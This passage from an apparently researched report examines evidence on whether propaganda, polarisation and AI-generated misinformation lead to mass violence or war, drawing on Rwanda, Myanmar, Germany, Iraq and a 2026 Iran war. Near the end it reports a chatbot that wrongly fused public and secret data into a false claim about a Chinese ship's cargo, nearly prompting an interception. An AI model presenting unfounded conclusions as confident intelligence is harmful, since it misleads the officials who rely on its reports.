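The indirect evidence on polarisation is mixed. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes studies by the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer in which AI-written messages reinforced what people already believed. Willer infers that heavy use of such messages could drive Americans further apart. But the chatbots in the election experiments moved opponents more than supporters, which would bring the two sides closer together. Hinds and colleagues describe a China-based operation that used AI to write divisive posts for both sides of American politics, but they do not report whether the posts made anyone more hostile.

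A better test would take place where people really use AI, last for months and measure hostility directly. Researchers could randomise protection against hateful propaganda, since no ethics board would let them spread it in randomly chosen towns. A social network could remove AI-run propaganda accounts quickly in some districts and continue as usual in others, while researchers tracked dislike of other groups, support for violence and reported attacks. They would need to assign whole districts rather than individuals because people pass on what they read to their neighbours. Removing human-run propaganda accounts in a third set of districts would help separate the effect of AI from that of propaganda in general.

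Such a study would need roughly 40,000 people in each group to detect a change of one percentage point on a question that divides people evenly, and more if researchers randomise by district. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their final survey. Even groups of 40,000 might be too small to detect a change in violence, which is much rarer than hostile opinion. Researchers might do better to look for accidents that cut some places off from AI propaganda but not others, as they have done with radio and social media.

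## Whether propaganda and polarisation cause mass violence

Researchers have not yet found a natural experiment that isolates the effect of AI propaganda on violence, so the best evidence comes from radio and social media. In Rwanda, the government and its militias were already organising killings, and radio propaganda probably drew more people into them. There is much less evidence that propaganda can start mass killing where nobody is organising it. Experiments that make people less hostile often leave their support for violence unchanged.

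### Why cause is hard to show

If villages where many people listen to a hateful radio station have more killings than villages where few do, the broadcasts may have led listeners to kill, but there are other possible explanations. People who already hate their neighbours are more likely to tune in, and the station's owners may have put their transmitters where they expected support. A government planning a massacre might also send broadcasts and militias to the same places, so that areas with more broadcasts would have more killings even if nobody listened.

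Researchers get round these problems by studying cases where something unrelated to violence cuts some people off from a medium, such as a hill that blocks a radio signal or a server failure that takes Facebook offline. In *War of the Waves*, Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020) used sunspots, which changed how well BBC radio reached occupied Italy from month to month during the Second World War. They found that BBC broadcasts strongly increased violence by the Italian resistance, so broadcasts can evidently increase violence without spreading ethnic hatred.

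### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

Members of Rwanda's Hutu majority governed the country in 1990, when a rebel army led by Tutsis, the largest minority, invaded. In April 1994 someone shot down the Hutu president's plane. Hutu extremists took over the government within days and organised the killing of Tutsis. By late July, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians had killed between 500,000 and a million people, which puts the genocide at or near the threshold for a catastrophe.

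Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. The most popular station was Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which Hutu extremists had founded in 1993. Its broadcasters called Tutsis cockroaches, described killing them as self-defence and made it clear that the government would not punish the killers.

Rwanda is so hilly that neighbouring villages could have very different radio reception. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses these differences to study the radio station RTLM's effect on violence. Radio engineers' software used the position and power of RTLM's two transmitters to predict whether the signal reached each 90-metre square of the country, which gave the share of each village that could receive the station. Yanagizawa-Drott measured violence by counting the people whom local courts later prosecuted for taking part in it.

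Hills might affect violence in other ways, since a militia may find a mountain village hard to reach. The study therefore compared villages within the same small district and adjusted for their altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hilltop happened to block the signal.

Full coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no coverage. Few villages had anything like full coverage, so the estimated effect on the whole country was much smaller:

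| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Share due to RTLM | Number due to RTLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militias and other organised groups | 77,000 | 29% | About 22,000 |
| Individuals outside such groups | 433,000 | 6.5% | About 28,000 |
| Total | 510,000 | 9.9% | About 51,000 |

Most of the effect on militias was indirect. Reception within a village accounted for about 6,000 additional militia members, while reception in other villages up to 10 kilometres away accounted for about 16,000. Interviews with killers suggest this happened because young militiamen drove in from the surrounding area to lead the larger attacks and put pressure on local men to join.

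Yanagizawa-Drott also checked the government station, Radio Rwanda, which broadcast much less extreme material. Villages that could receive it had no more violence than others, so radio reception alone does not explain the result. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of violence, because a village with few surviving witnesses may have had few trials. But a separate household survey also found that mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children.

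If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, an assumption Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths. The United States considered jamming the station, at an estimated cost of about $4 million, but decided against it. On these figures, jamming would have cost about $80 per life saved if the extremists had found no other way to spread their message.

The estimate of a tenth covers only effects that varied from village to village. If RTLM helped extremists in the capital defeat moderates in the government, comparing neighbouring villages would not reveal the consequences, because the whole country suffered them. The study also cannot show whether the genocide would have begun without the station.

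### Two challenges to the Rwandan estimate

In 2002, the political scientist Scott Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, chosen at random in 15 prisons. He reports in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that about 85 per cent of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part. None named it as the main reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. Their motives included fear of punishment by other Hutus, fear of the rebels, revenge and the chance to loot.

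Straus also found that the timing does not fit a simple account in which broadcasts set off the killing. Most of the murders took place in April, but the surviving recordings become consistently inflammatory only from mid-May. Few recordings exist from the first month, so Straus cannot rule out that RTLM broadcast worse material then. The international court that tried RTLM's founders listed about ten cases in which the station named people or places and attacks followed, nearly all around the capital.

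These findings may be compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's. A man recruited at his door by a militia could truthfully say that radio had not influenced him, even if RTLM had influenced the militia's leader. The 15 per cent who did blame radio were also more likely to have led attacks and committed more violence. They may have been the most violent men to begin with, as Straus points out, or they may have been blaming radio for their own choices.

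Straus concluded that RTLM had "marginal and conditional effects", mainly by helping extremists to coordinate and by showing everyone else who was in charge. He kept that conclusion in a later version, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019). His argument is strongest against the view that Rwandans took up weapons simply because the station, which some called a "radio machete", told them to.

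Danning (2018) raises the other challenge in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, arguing that reception in a village is a poor measure of how many of its people heard the station. Rural Africans often carried radios to the fields or listened together in bars. One Rwandan militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told his neighbours what he had heard. About 34 per cent of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20 per cent of people had reception.

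This is a fair criticism of the estimate's precision, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too high. If people in villages with bad reception heard RTLM anyway, exposure differed less between villages with good and bad reception than the map suggests, so comparing them would tend to understate the station's effect. The comparison would overstate the effect only if the errors in the map were related to some other cause of violence. Danning suggests they could have been, since terrain may have affected both reception and where people chose to live.

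Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also tested whether radio reception helps to predict violence. Given two villages chosen at random, Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model identified the one with more violence 64.4 per cent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 per cent of the time without it. Reception is therefore almost useless for predicting where the killing was worst. But this is roughly what one would expect of a cause responsible for a tenth of the participation, because other differences between villages would outweigh it.

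A tenth remains the best available estimate of the share of participation in the Rwandan genocide caused by RTLM's broadcasts, though the true figure could be a good deal higher or lower. Even Danning accepts that the broadcasts probably contributed to some killings. If the estimate is right, about 459,000 people would still have taken part without RTLM.

### Hatred without killing in Croatia

Radio can also increase hatred without causing a massacre. Serbs and Croats fought a war from 1991 to 1995 that killed about 20,000 people. More than a decade later, Serbian public radio was still nationalistic and reached some Croatian villages across the border. The broadcasts were meant for Serbs, but Croats understand the language, and many tuned in for the music.

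For *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2011), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues visited 139 of these villages with an ordinary radio and found that 16 could receive the Serbian stations. In the 2007 election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties, which averaged about 7 per cent of the vote, did 2.6 percentage points better in villages with reception. Graffiti such as "Kill a Serb" was also more common there. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect.

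A laboratory experiment supports the idea that the broadcasts were responsible. Croatian students who heard news and songs from Serbian public radio, including a song about an alleged war criminal, expressed more hostility to Serbs than students who heard Croatian radio. Less nationalistic material from an independent Serbian station had a smaller effect.

Sixteen villages is a small sample. The researchers found no effect in the same villages in the 2003 election, for which their data were worse, but they found one again in 2011. They estimate that the radio persuaded only 3 or 4 per cent of the listeners who would not otherwise have voted for the extreme nationalists.

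The Croatian study found hostility in votes and graffiti. It also measured attitudes, but not violence. Like Rwanda, the villages it studied had a recent war and hostile broadcasts, but no militia was recruiting there and no government was promising killers that they could keep what they looted.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Germany took in about a million refugees in 2015 and 2016, and some Germans attacked them. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017. Most involved damage to refugees' homes, but 534 were assaults and 225 were arson. They measured how much hostility was circulating each week by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party.

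In weeks with many such posts, attacks increased most in places where more people used Facebook. The researchers measured Facebook use partly by counting local followers of the AfD page, who might be more likely to attack refugees for other reasons. So they repeated the analysis with followers of the Nutella page, because the chocolate spread is popular with Germans of every political view, and found the same pattern.

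Müller and Schwarz then looked at weeks when Facebook or the local internet failed. During these outages, the link between online hostility and attacks disappeared. The link was also weaker when other news, such as the European football championship, drew attention away from refugees.

This is fairly good evidence that social media helped turn hostility into attacks, but the outages provide less information than their number suggests. The major Facebook outages fell in about nine of the 111 weeks. The local internet failures covered roughly 300 combinations of a town and a week. At the average rate in the data, we would expect only about two attacks across those 300, so a few more or fewer could change the result.

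Müller and Schwarz don't claim that Facebook created the hatred, which they say had many other sources. They found a similar pattern in the United States. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) reports that anti-Muslim hate crimes increased more after the 2016 presidential primaries in counties with more Twitter users, and that Donald Trump's tweets about Muslims predicted hate crimes over the following days.

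Hate crimes like these are very different from organised killing. A few people can set fire to a refugee hostel in a night, but murdering thousands takes weeks and many participants. The German police were also trying to catch the arsonists.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Myanmar is the best-known case in which investigators have linked a social media platform to mass killing. In August 2017, after insurgents from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, attacked police posts, the army began a campaign of murder, rape and arson. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate.

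The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar found that people seeking to spread hatred had used Facebook effectively in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It judged the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining role". Facebook later accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence, and it removed the accounts of the army's commander and other officers.

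The mission established that army officers and nationalists spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, and that the company failed to stop them. It did not determine how many people died as a result. It did not compare places with and without Facebook, and it called for an independent study of how far the posts had led to violence.

Soldiers also did much of the killing in 2017 as part of a military operation, and the army could have given the same orders without Facebook. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar had internet access, violence in the same region had already driven more than 100,000 people from their homes, most of them Rohingya. Facebook may still have made the 2017 campaign more popular among the majority and encouraged civilians to join in. Danning cites a study by Bergren and Bailard which found that violent ethnic conflict was less common in parts of Myanmar with more mobile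 phones, but that result is about phones in general, not hateful posts.

Facebook's recommender system is a form of AI, and Amnesty International argued in 2022 that it had promoted hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar because hateful content held users' attention. If so, AI contributed to an atrocity before anyone could generate a convincing fake video, though nobody has measured how much.

### Media that reduced violence or hostility

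Radio has also saved lives. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that kidnapped children and forced them to fight, spent years attacking villages in central Africa. Local stations broadcast messages urging its fighters to desert and go home. In *The Reach of Radio* (2020), Armand, Atwell and Gomes estimated the effect of these messages using differences in reception caused by the terrain, much as Yanagizawa-Drott had. Where the messages could be heard, more fighters deserted, and there were fewer deaths and fewer attacks on civilians.

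The messages were aimed at a small group of armed people, many of whom had been forced to join, and offered them a way to leave. They did not need to make the public less hateful. As in Rwanda, it seems to have mattered a great deal that the broadcasts reached fighters.

In July 2019, Asimovic and colleagues assigned randomly chosen Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate their accounts for the week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when posts about the war were likely to be especially bitter. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the people who left Facebook came to think worse of other ethnic groups. The effect seemed to depend on where people lived, perhaps because in a town where nearly everyone belongs to one group, Facebook is one of the few places to meet anyone else.

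One week is short, and the study measured attitudes in peacetime, but it shows that removing social media can increase hostility. The same medium may do harm in one place and good in another, even when the users are similar. Danning lists studies in which mobile phone coverage was associated with more violence in Africa but fewer attacks on troops in Iraq. Phones help fighters organise and also help frightened neighbours report them.

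### Whether less hostility means less support for violence

People who argue that AI makes civil conflict more likely often assume that affective polarisation leads to violence. If it does, reducing people's dislike of their opponents should also reduce their support for attacking them. In 2023 Voelkel and colleagues tested this in experiments with 8,385 people in the United States. Some participants learned that they had misjudged the other party's supporters, some thought about a friend who belonged to the other party, and some saw leaders of the two parties being friendly. All three treatments reduced hostility, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that any of them reduced support for partisan violence.

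A larger experiment by Voelkel and others compared 25 treatments on about 32,000 Americans. Nearly all the treatments reduced hostility, but only some reduced support for violence, and those effects were smaller.

People's beliefs about the other side's intentions may matter more than whether they like it, because a person who feels no hatred may still attack a neighbour out of fear. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (2022), Mernyk and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated how many of their opponents supported violence. Telling people the true figure cut their own support by about a third in one experiment, and in another the reduction was still detectable about a month later. This fits the case of Rwanda, where RTLM told Hutus that Tutsis were coming to kill them.

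Social media feeds can also affect partisan hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democracy. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users. Seeing fewer such posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder.

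This effect is larger than the one found in the three-month Facebook and Instagram experiment, probably because a chronological feed removes the algorithm but not the hateful posts. But the main result concerns warmth, and Voelkel and colleagues' experiments show that inferring support for violence from warmth is risky. Answering a survey question about violence is also very different from taking part in it. There is now reasonably good evidence that AI-ranked feeds can increase affective polarisation, but none that this increase leads to organised killing.

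### When media contribute, and what AI could change

The cases differ in many ways, but killing on a large scale took place only where people were already fighting and an organised force took part:

| Case | Conflict at the time | Organised armed force | Role of the state | Measured effect of the medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | Civil war | Army and militias | Organised the killing | About a tenth of participation |
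| Occupied Italy | World war | Resistance | Occupiers fought the resistance | More resistance violence |
| Myanmar, 2017 | Insurgency | Army | Carried out the killing | Not measured |
| Croatia, 2007 | None; war had ended in 1995 | None | Did not organise violence | More extremist votes and graffiti |
| Germany, 2015–17 | None | None | Prosecuted attackers | More attacks on refugees |

Five cases cannot prove that these conditions are necessary. Researchers also tend to study places where mass violence has happened, so they may miss countries where propaganda met all the conditions and had no effect.

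The effect of propaganda also depends on its audience. RTLM had less effect in villages where more people had been to primary school or could read, perhaps because they could check its claims against newspapers. Danning describes research by Adena and colleagues, who found that antisemitic radio in Nazi Germany increased denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism but reduced them in places without one.

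AI does little to provide an armed force or a government willing to protect murderers. RTLM's promise that killers would go unpunished worked because it was true, and Rwandans could see that soldiers were also killing Hutus who objected. A forged recording of a president might make the same promise, but people would soon notice if the police began arresting those who acted on it. The forgery would be most dangerous where communication had broken down or where local officials wanted an excuse for violence.

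AI could change what frightened people believe about their enemies. A fake video of an atrocity appears to support the claim that the other side is coming to kill them, and people can now make such videos cheaply in the language of a small region. But older kinds of disinformation can create the same fear, and they still outnumbered deepfakes in Sudanese feeds. AI's additional effect on this fear is therefore unknown and may so far be small.

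AI may also help to prevent violence. In early 2015 Facebook had only two people who could review posts in Burmese, according to Reuters. Language models can now screen far more posts than any such team, and Piccardi and colleagues showed that these models can be used to move hateful posts down a feed. This will happen in the countries at greatest risk only if platforms pay for it there.

Violence in Rwanda spread from village to village through recruitment, so a chatbot that persuaded only a few militia leaders could matter if each recruited a hundred men. But these leaders need followers, weapons and some confidence that nobody will stop them. A government set on killing can provide all of these, and it already has radio stations and loyal officials, so AI would add relatively little to its power. AI might add more to the power of a small group without a radio station, but that group would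 also lack the army that made the violence in Rwanda and Myanmar so deadly.

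## Whether public opinion and polarisation lead governments into war

Because governments have armies, a misled or angry public could cause far more deaths by pushing its leaders into a war than by rioting, if those leaders do what the public wants. Experiments suggest that leaders do pay attention to public opinion. But in the best-known wars that began with false claims, leaders misled the public more than they gave in to public pressure.

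### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of why rational governments go to war. War is expensive for both sides, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand to something like its probable result. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would cost each $20. Each can expect $30 from war (half of $100, minus the $20 cost), so both should prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

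More generally, let p be state A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B as shares of the prize. Both states prefer peace if a settlement gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Anyone explaining a war has to show why the two governments failed to agree on a share in that range.

Fearon's first explanation is that each government knows things the other does not and has reasons to bluff. If both are certain of winning, each demands at least $80 and no division satisfies both. Smaller errors can still leave room for a deal. If each puts its chances at 65 per cent, each expects $45 from fighting and would accept an even split. At 75 per cent, each demands at least $55, so they cannot reach a deal.

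The two governments could correct such errors by sharing what they know, but each may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it to protect a surprise attack. German leaders in 1914 could have asked Britain whether it would fight, but they had little reason to believe the answer. A government can make its threats more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops or making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. But these signals can also raise the risk of war.

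False information, such as forged reports that enemy soldiers are deserting, can make a government too confident. It can also anger the public, which makes a leader's threats more credible. That may persuade the other side to give way, but it also makes it harder for the leader to back down if the other side refuses. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that governments can count a rival's ships but not its AI capabilities, which leaves more room for bluffing and error.

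Fearon's second explanation is that states cannot always trust each other's promises. A country that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack now, because nothing would stop the rival from breaking a deal later. Forged evidence of a secret weapons programme could create this fear even if none existed. Denials would do little to calm it, since a rival that did have a secret programme would also deny it.

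Fearon is less convinced that states fight because some things cannot be divided, since one side can usually compensate the other. When a dispute does seem to allow no compromise, Fearon suspects domestic politics is often the reason. A public that has watched a forged video of foreign soldiers wrecking a shrine might remove any leader who agreed to share the site.

Fearon deliberately leaves out irrational leaders. The political scientist Robert Jervis studied leaders' mistakes, most fully in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. He argued that leaders fit new information to what they already believe. Leaders tend to see a rival's actions as more hostile and better coordinated than they are, and to assume the rival knows that they have peaceful intentions. When a rival buys weapons out of fear, leaders see preparations for an attack and buy more weapons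 themselves.

If Jervis is right, even a crude forgery could persuade a leader as long as it confirms what they already suspect, and exposing it may not change their mind. Propaganda spread long before a crisis could also create the suspicion that later shapes how leaders interpret ambiguous evidence.

### Whether leaders follow the public

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), reported in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*. They invited 288 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and 87 took part. Of these, 43 per cent had been ministers or deputy ministers.

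The participants read about ten terrorists who had entered Israel through a tunnel near the Lebanese border. Israeli soldiers caught some of them, but others escaped back to Lebanon. The security establishment disagreed about whether to attack the terrorists' bases, and opponents warned of a large-scale conflict. Only public opinion varied, according to the study's supplementary information. Some participants read that more than 75 per cent of voters wanted an attack, and that citizens were demonstrating and writing letters in favour of one. The others read that the public was just as strongly against it.

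The politicians were more willing to attack when the public was in favour, and they expected serious political damage if they defied it. Each group had only about 43 people, so the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 21 percentage points either way. This makes the experiment better evidence that public opinion has an effect than of how large the effect is. The participants answered anonymously, so they had nothing to gain by pleasing voters, and real pressure might have affected them more.

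Tomz and colleagues also asked Israeli and American citizens to choose between invented parties or candidates whose features varied at random. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. The public can therefore influence decisions about war by choosing who makes them. A disinformation campaign that helped to elect a reckless leader might contribute to a war years later.

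Public opinion can also prevent wars. *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) reports experiments in the United States and Britain in which people were much less willing to support strikes on a democracy than on an otherwise identical autocracy. Respondents mostly saw the democracy as less threatening and an attack on it as less moral. Propaganda could weaken this restraint by convincing people that a democratic rival is really a dictatorship planning an attack.

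The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a useful real-world test of whether public opinion leads governments into war. *Trump starts a war with Iran that few Americans support* (Morris) reports that 27 to 33 per cent of Americans supported military action in January and February. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviews polls from the first two months of the war and finds no majority in favour at any point. In mid-March, two thirds of Americans wanted to end their country's involvement quickly, even without achieving all its goals.

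The American public did not push President Trump into this war, and its opposition did not prevent it. Opinion may still have affected how the war went, for instance by making a ceasefire more attractive, but polls can't show whether it did. In Israel, by contrast, a Channel 12 poll published nine days before the attack found that 59 per cent of Israelis supported joining an American strike (*59% of Israelis support joining potential US strikes on Iran, poll finds*, 2026).

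Fear of an enemy did not automatically produce support for attacking it either. Two days before the war, AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump's decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026) reported that 80 per cent of Americans were at least moderately concerned about Iran's nuclear programme as a direct threat, but 56 per cent had little or no trust in Trump's judgement on using force. A propagandist may therefore make people afraid of a foreign country without getting them to support a war.

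### What polarisation does to foreign policy

According to the Niskanen Center's summary of his 2018 article *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Kenneth Schultz argues that polarisation makes it harder for a country to sign treaties or use force, because the opposition will not support anything risky. He argues that it also makes it harder to learn from failures, because the parties disagree about what went wrong, and to keep commitments, because policy changes so much when a new party takes power. If force does become harder to use, polarisation could prevent some wars, but unreliable commitments could cause others by making it harder to reassure an enemy or deter an attack on an ally.

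Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, makes a related argument about accountability. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to react to imaginary crises with a foreign adversary. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half Donald Trump. People tended to approve of an action when their own party's president took it and to disapprove when the other party's president did the same. If supporters will approve of almost anything their president does, the president has less to fear from starting a foolish war.

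The 2026 war fits this pattern. A Marist poll found that 84 per cent of Republicans backed the strikes and 86 per cent of Democrats opposed them, according to PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds*. Myrick points out that Republicans supported Trump even though he had campaigned on a foreign policy that was hard to reconcile with intervention in the Middle East.

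Iran is also the best example of how polarisation might lead to war by making promises less trustworthy. While Barack Obama's government was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, the Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter telling Iran's leaders that a later president could easily reverse any deal. The two governments reached a deal in 2015 without bipartisan support in the United States, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Myrick wonders whether a bipartisan deal might have lasted and prevented the 2026 war, but hesitates to draw a direct connection.

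Even if it would have, information harm may have contributed little. Cotton's warning was accurate, and Republicans had ordinary political reasons to oppose the deal. American policy may also be steadier than this example suggests. Friedman (2024) argues in *International Security* that most of the parties' recent disputes concern newer foreign policy goals, and that neither party has abandoned long-standing commitments that both once supported.

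*Polarisation, accountability and interstate conflict* provides the most direct evidence that polarisation makes conflict more likely. It combines data on international crises with a measure of polarisation among politicians. Leaders of more polarised countries were more likely to be involved in starting disputes, and those disputes were more likely to turn into prolonged conflicts. The proposed explanation, similar to Myrick's, is that voters who care mainly about keeping the other side out will not punish their own side for a reckless foreign policy.

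This is a correlation, and a dangerous neighbour could cause both the polarisation and the disputes. Myrick names South Korea, Taiwan and Israel as places where security is more central to party politics than in the United States, and all three face serious threats. The study measures how far politicians disagree, whereas the usual worry about AI is that it will make ordinary people hate each other. Most disputes between states also kill few people or none.

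Polarisation may also affect which countries people want to fight. *The Left-Wing Peace & The Right-Wing Peace* uses data on disputes and two experiments with Americans to argue that people are less willing to use force against countries that share their ideology. People see countries with the opposite ideology as more threatening, and polarisation makes this bias worse.

Another fear is that the leader of a divided country might start a war to unite it. This probably wouldn't work in the United States. Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, found that foreign threats did little to reduce polarisation there, including in an experiment that emphasised the danger from China. Trump's average approval rating fell from 41 to 39 per cent in the first weeks of the Iran war. But a leader who expected a surge of support might still start a war.

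There is fairly good evidence that polarisation weakens the checks on leaders and makes commitments less reliable. There is some evidence that it leads to more disputes, but very little that it leads to wars on the scale of a million deaths.

### Who misled whom

The main objection to this pathway is that it may have cause and effect backwards. Leaders who have already decided on war often spread falsehoods to win support for it. In those cases, the falsehoods help cause the war only if the leaders could not have gone ahead without them.

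In August 1964, North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, American ships reported a second attack, which almost certainly never happened. Within hours, the commander on the scene doubted many of the reports and recommended a full review. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that day anyway. Three days later, Congress authorised Johnson to use force in South-East Asia, with only two senators voting against.

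Johnson's government received faulty intelligence about the second attack. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that the agency's analysts had misread intercepted messages and then withheld evidence that contradicted their report, apparently to hide their mistake rather than to please the White House. But the government also misled the public by presenting the attack as certain and unprovoked. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, falsely told senators that the navy knew nothing about South Vietnamese raids on the nearby coast.

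The Vietnam War killed well over a million people, so it counts as a catastrophe, and a false report of an attack helped give Johnson the legal authority to fight it. It is much less clear that the report caused the war. Officials had drafted a congressional resolution months earlier, and Johnson did not send combat units until March 1965, after real attacks on American bases. Without the false report, Johnson would probably have found another occasion to ask Congress for authority.

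Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. One of their sources was an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who had made up a story about mobile laboratories for producing biological weapons. Saddam added to the confusion by obstructing inspectors for years, even though he denied having the weapons. He later told an American interrogator that he had not wanted to look weak to Iran. This is close to Fearon's first explanation, in which a government hides the truth from one rival and so misleads another.

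President George W. Bush's administration then claimed more than its intelligence supported. A Senate committee concluded in 2008 that statements suggesting a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, did not reflect what the intelligence agencies believed. According to the minutes of a British government meeting in July 2002, the head of the foreign intelligence service reported that in Washington "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". An official American inquiry found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but it did not examine how politicians had used those conclusions.

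In Iraq, leaders were wrong about the weapons because their intelligence was wrong, but they also misled the public about how strong the evidence was and about al-Qaeda. According to Morris, support was in the low to mid 70s percent when the invasion began. The falsehoods may well have been necessary for the war, because it is hard to imagine the British Parliament voting for the invasion without the claims about weapons. Leaders can therefore depend on a falsehood that they produced themselves.

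Exposing a forgery may do little to prevent a war. On 7 March 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the United Nations Security Council that documents supposedly proving Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger were fakes. The invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later. A better forgery would have made little difference, because the leaders had almost certainly made up their minds and had other arguments for war.

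The 2026 war with Iran shows that a government may not need to convince most people. Officials told congressional staff that intelligence did not suggest Iran was preparing a pre-emptive strike (Scott, Kingston and colleagues, 2026, *Trump admin told congressional staff that intel suggested Iran wasn't preparing...*). The next day Trump said the country had been "very nearly under threat" from Iran (ABC News, 2026, *Trump contradicts US intelligence on Iran, doesn't address regime change as before*). Most voters in a Quinnipiac poll that week did not believe Iran had posed an imminent military threat. The war continued anyway, perhaps because a president can order air strikes without the votes and the large army that invading Iraq required.

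These cases show that governments did not need AI to produce or exploit falsehoods. Because governments chose to fight in all of them, they cannot show how often misinformation pushes the public towards a war that leaders then refuse to fight.

### What AI would have to change

To make this link much stronger, AI would probably have to create public pressure for a war that leaders did not already want. That would take a very large change in opinion. The share of voters who supported an attack differed by more than 50 percentage points between the two versions of the Knesset scenario. Persuasive chatbots would probably move a country's average opinion far less, because few people would talk to one about the dispute. A shocking video might do much more during a crisis, but the persuasion experiments did not test one.

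Faking public opinion might be easier than changing it. The politicians in the Knesset experiment learned about the public from polls, demonstrations and letters. AI could write the letters, so a legislator might respond to public anger that does not exist. Polls and street demonstrations are harder to fake, so a legislator who checked them would often discover the deception.

AI could also help leaders who want a war but lack the evidence to win a close vote, since a convincing forgery might persuade the last few doubters in parliament. AI would matter much less to a leader like Johnson, whom Congress supported almost unanimously, or like Trump in 2026, who did not wait for Congress's approval.

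Researchers could test the effect of fake letters fairly cheaply by repeating the Knesset experiment, giving everyone the same poll result and varying only the number of letters. To test whether AI-driven hatred matters, they would need to check whether a country gets into more disputes as its affective polarisation rises, after allowing for changes in the threats it faces.

To show that AI had pushed a real government into war, researchers would need private records of leaders who were reluctant to fight, and evidence that AI had changed public opinion before those leaders changed their minds. Even good records may not settle the question. In 1898, after an explosion sank the battleship *Maine*, American newspapers blamed Spain without proof. President William McKinley had hoped to avoid war, but two months after the explosion he asked Congress for authority to fight. Historians have had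 McKinley's papers for generations and still disagree about how much the newspapers influenced his decision.

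## Whether false information in a crisis can trigger an attack

A forger who wants to start a war does not need to sway the public if he can mislead the few people who give the orders. False information has triggered attacks before. In August 1964, the United States launched air strikes on North Vietnam in response to a reported naval attack that almost certainly never happened. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Neither error involved AI, and it remains unclear whether AI makes such errors more common and how often someone will catch them in time.

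AI can expose decision-makers to false information through their own intelligence service, a caller who impersonates an official, or fabricated material that spreads in public. The best evidence so far concerns a mistake inside an intelligence service.

### A chatbot's report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026).

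The analyst used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. American forces planned to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

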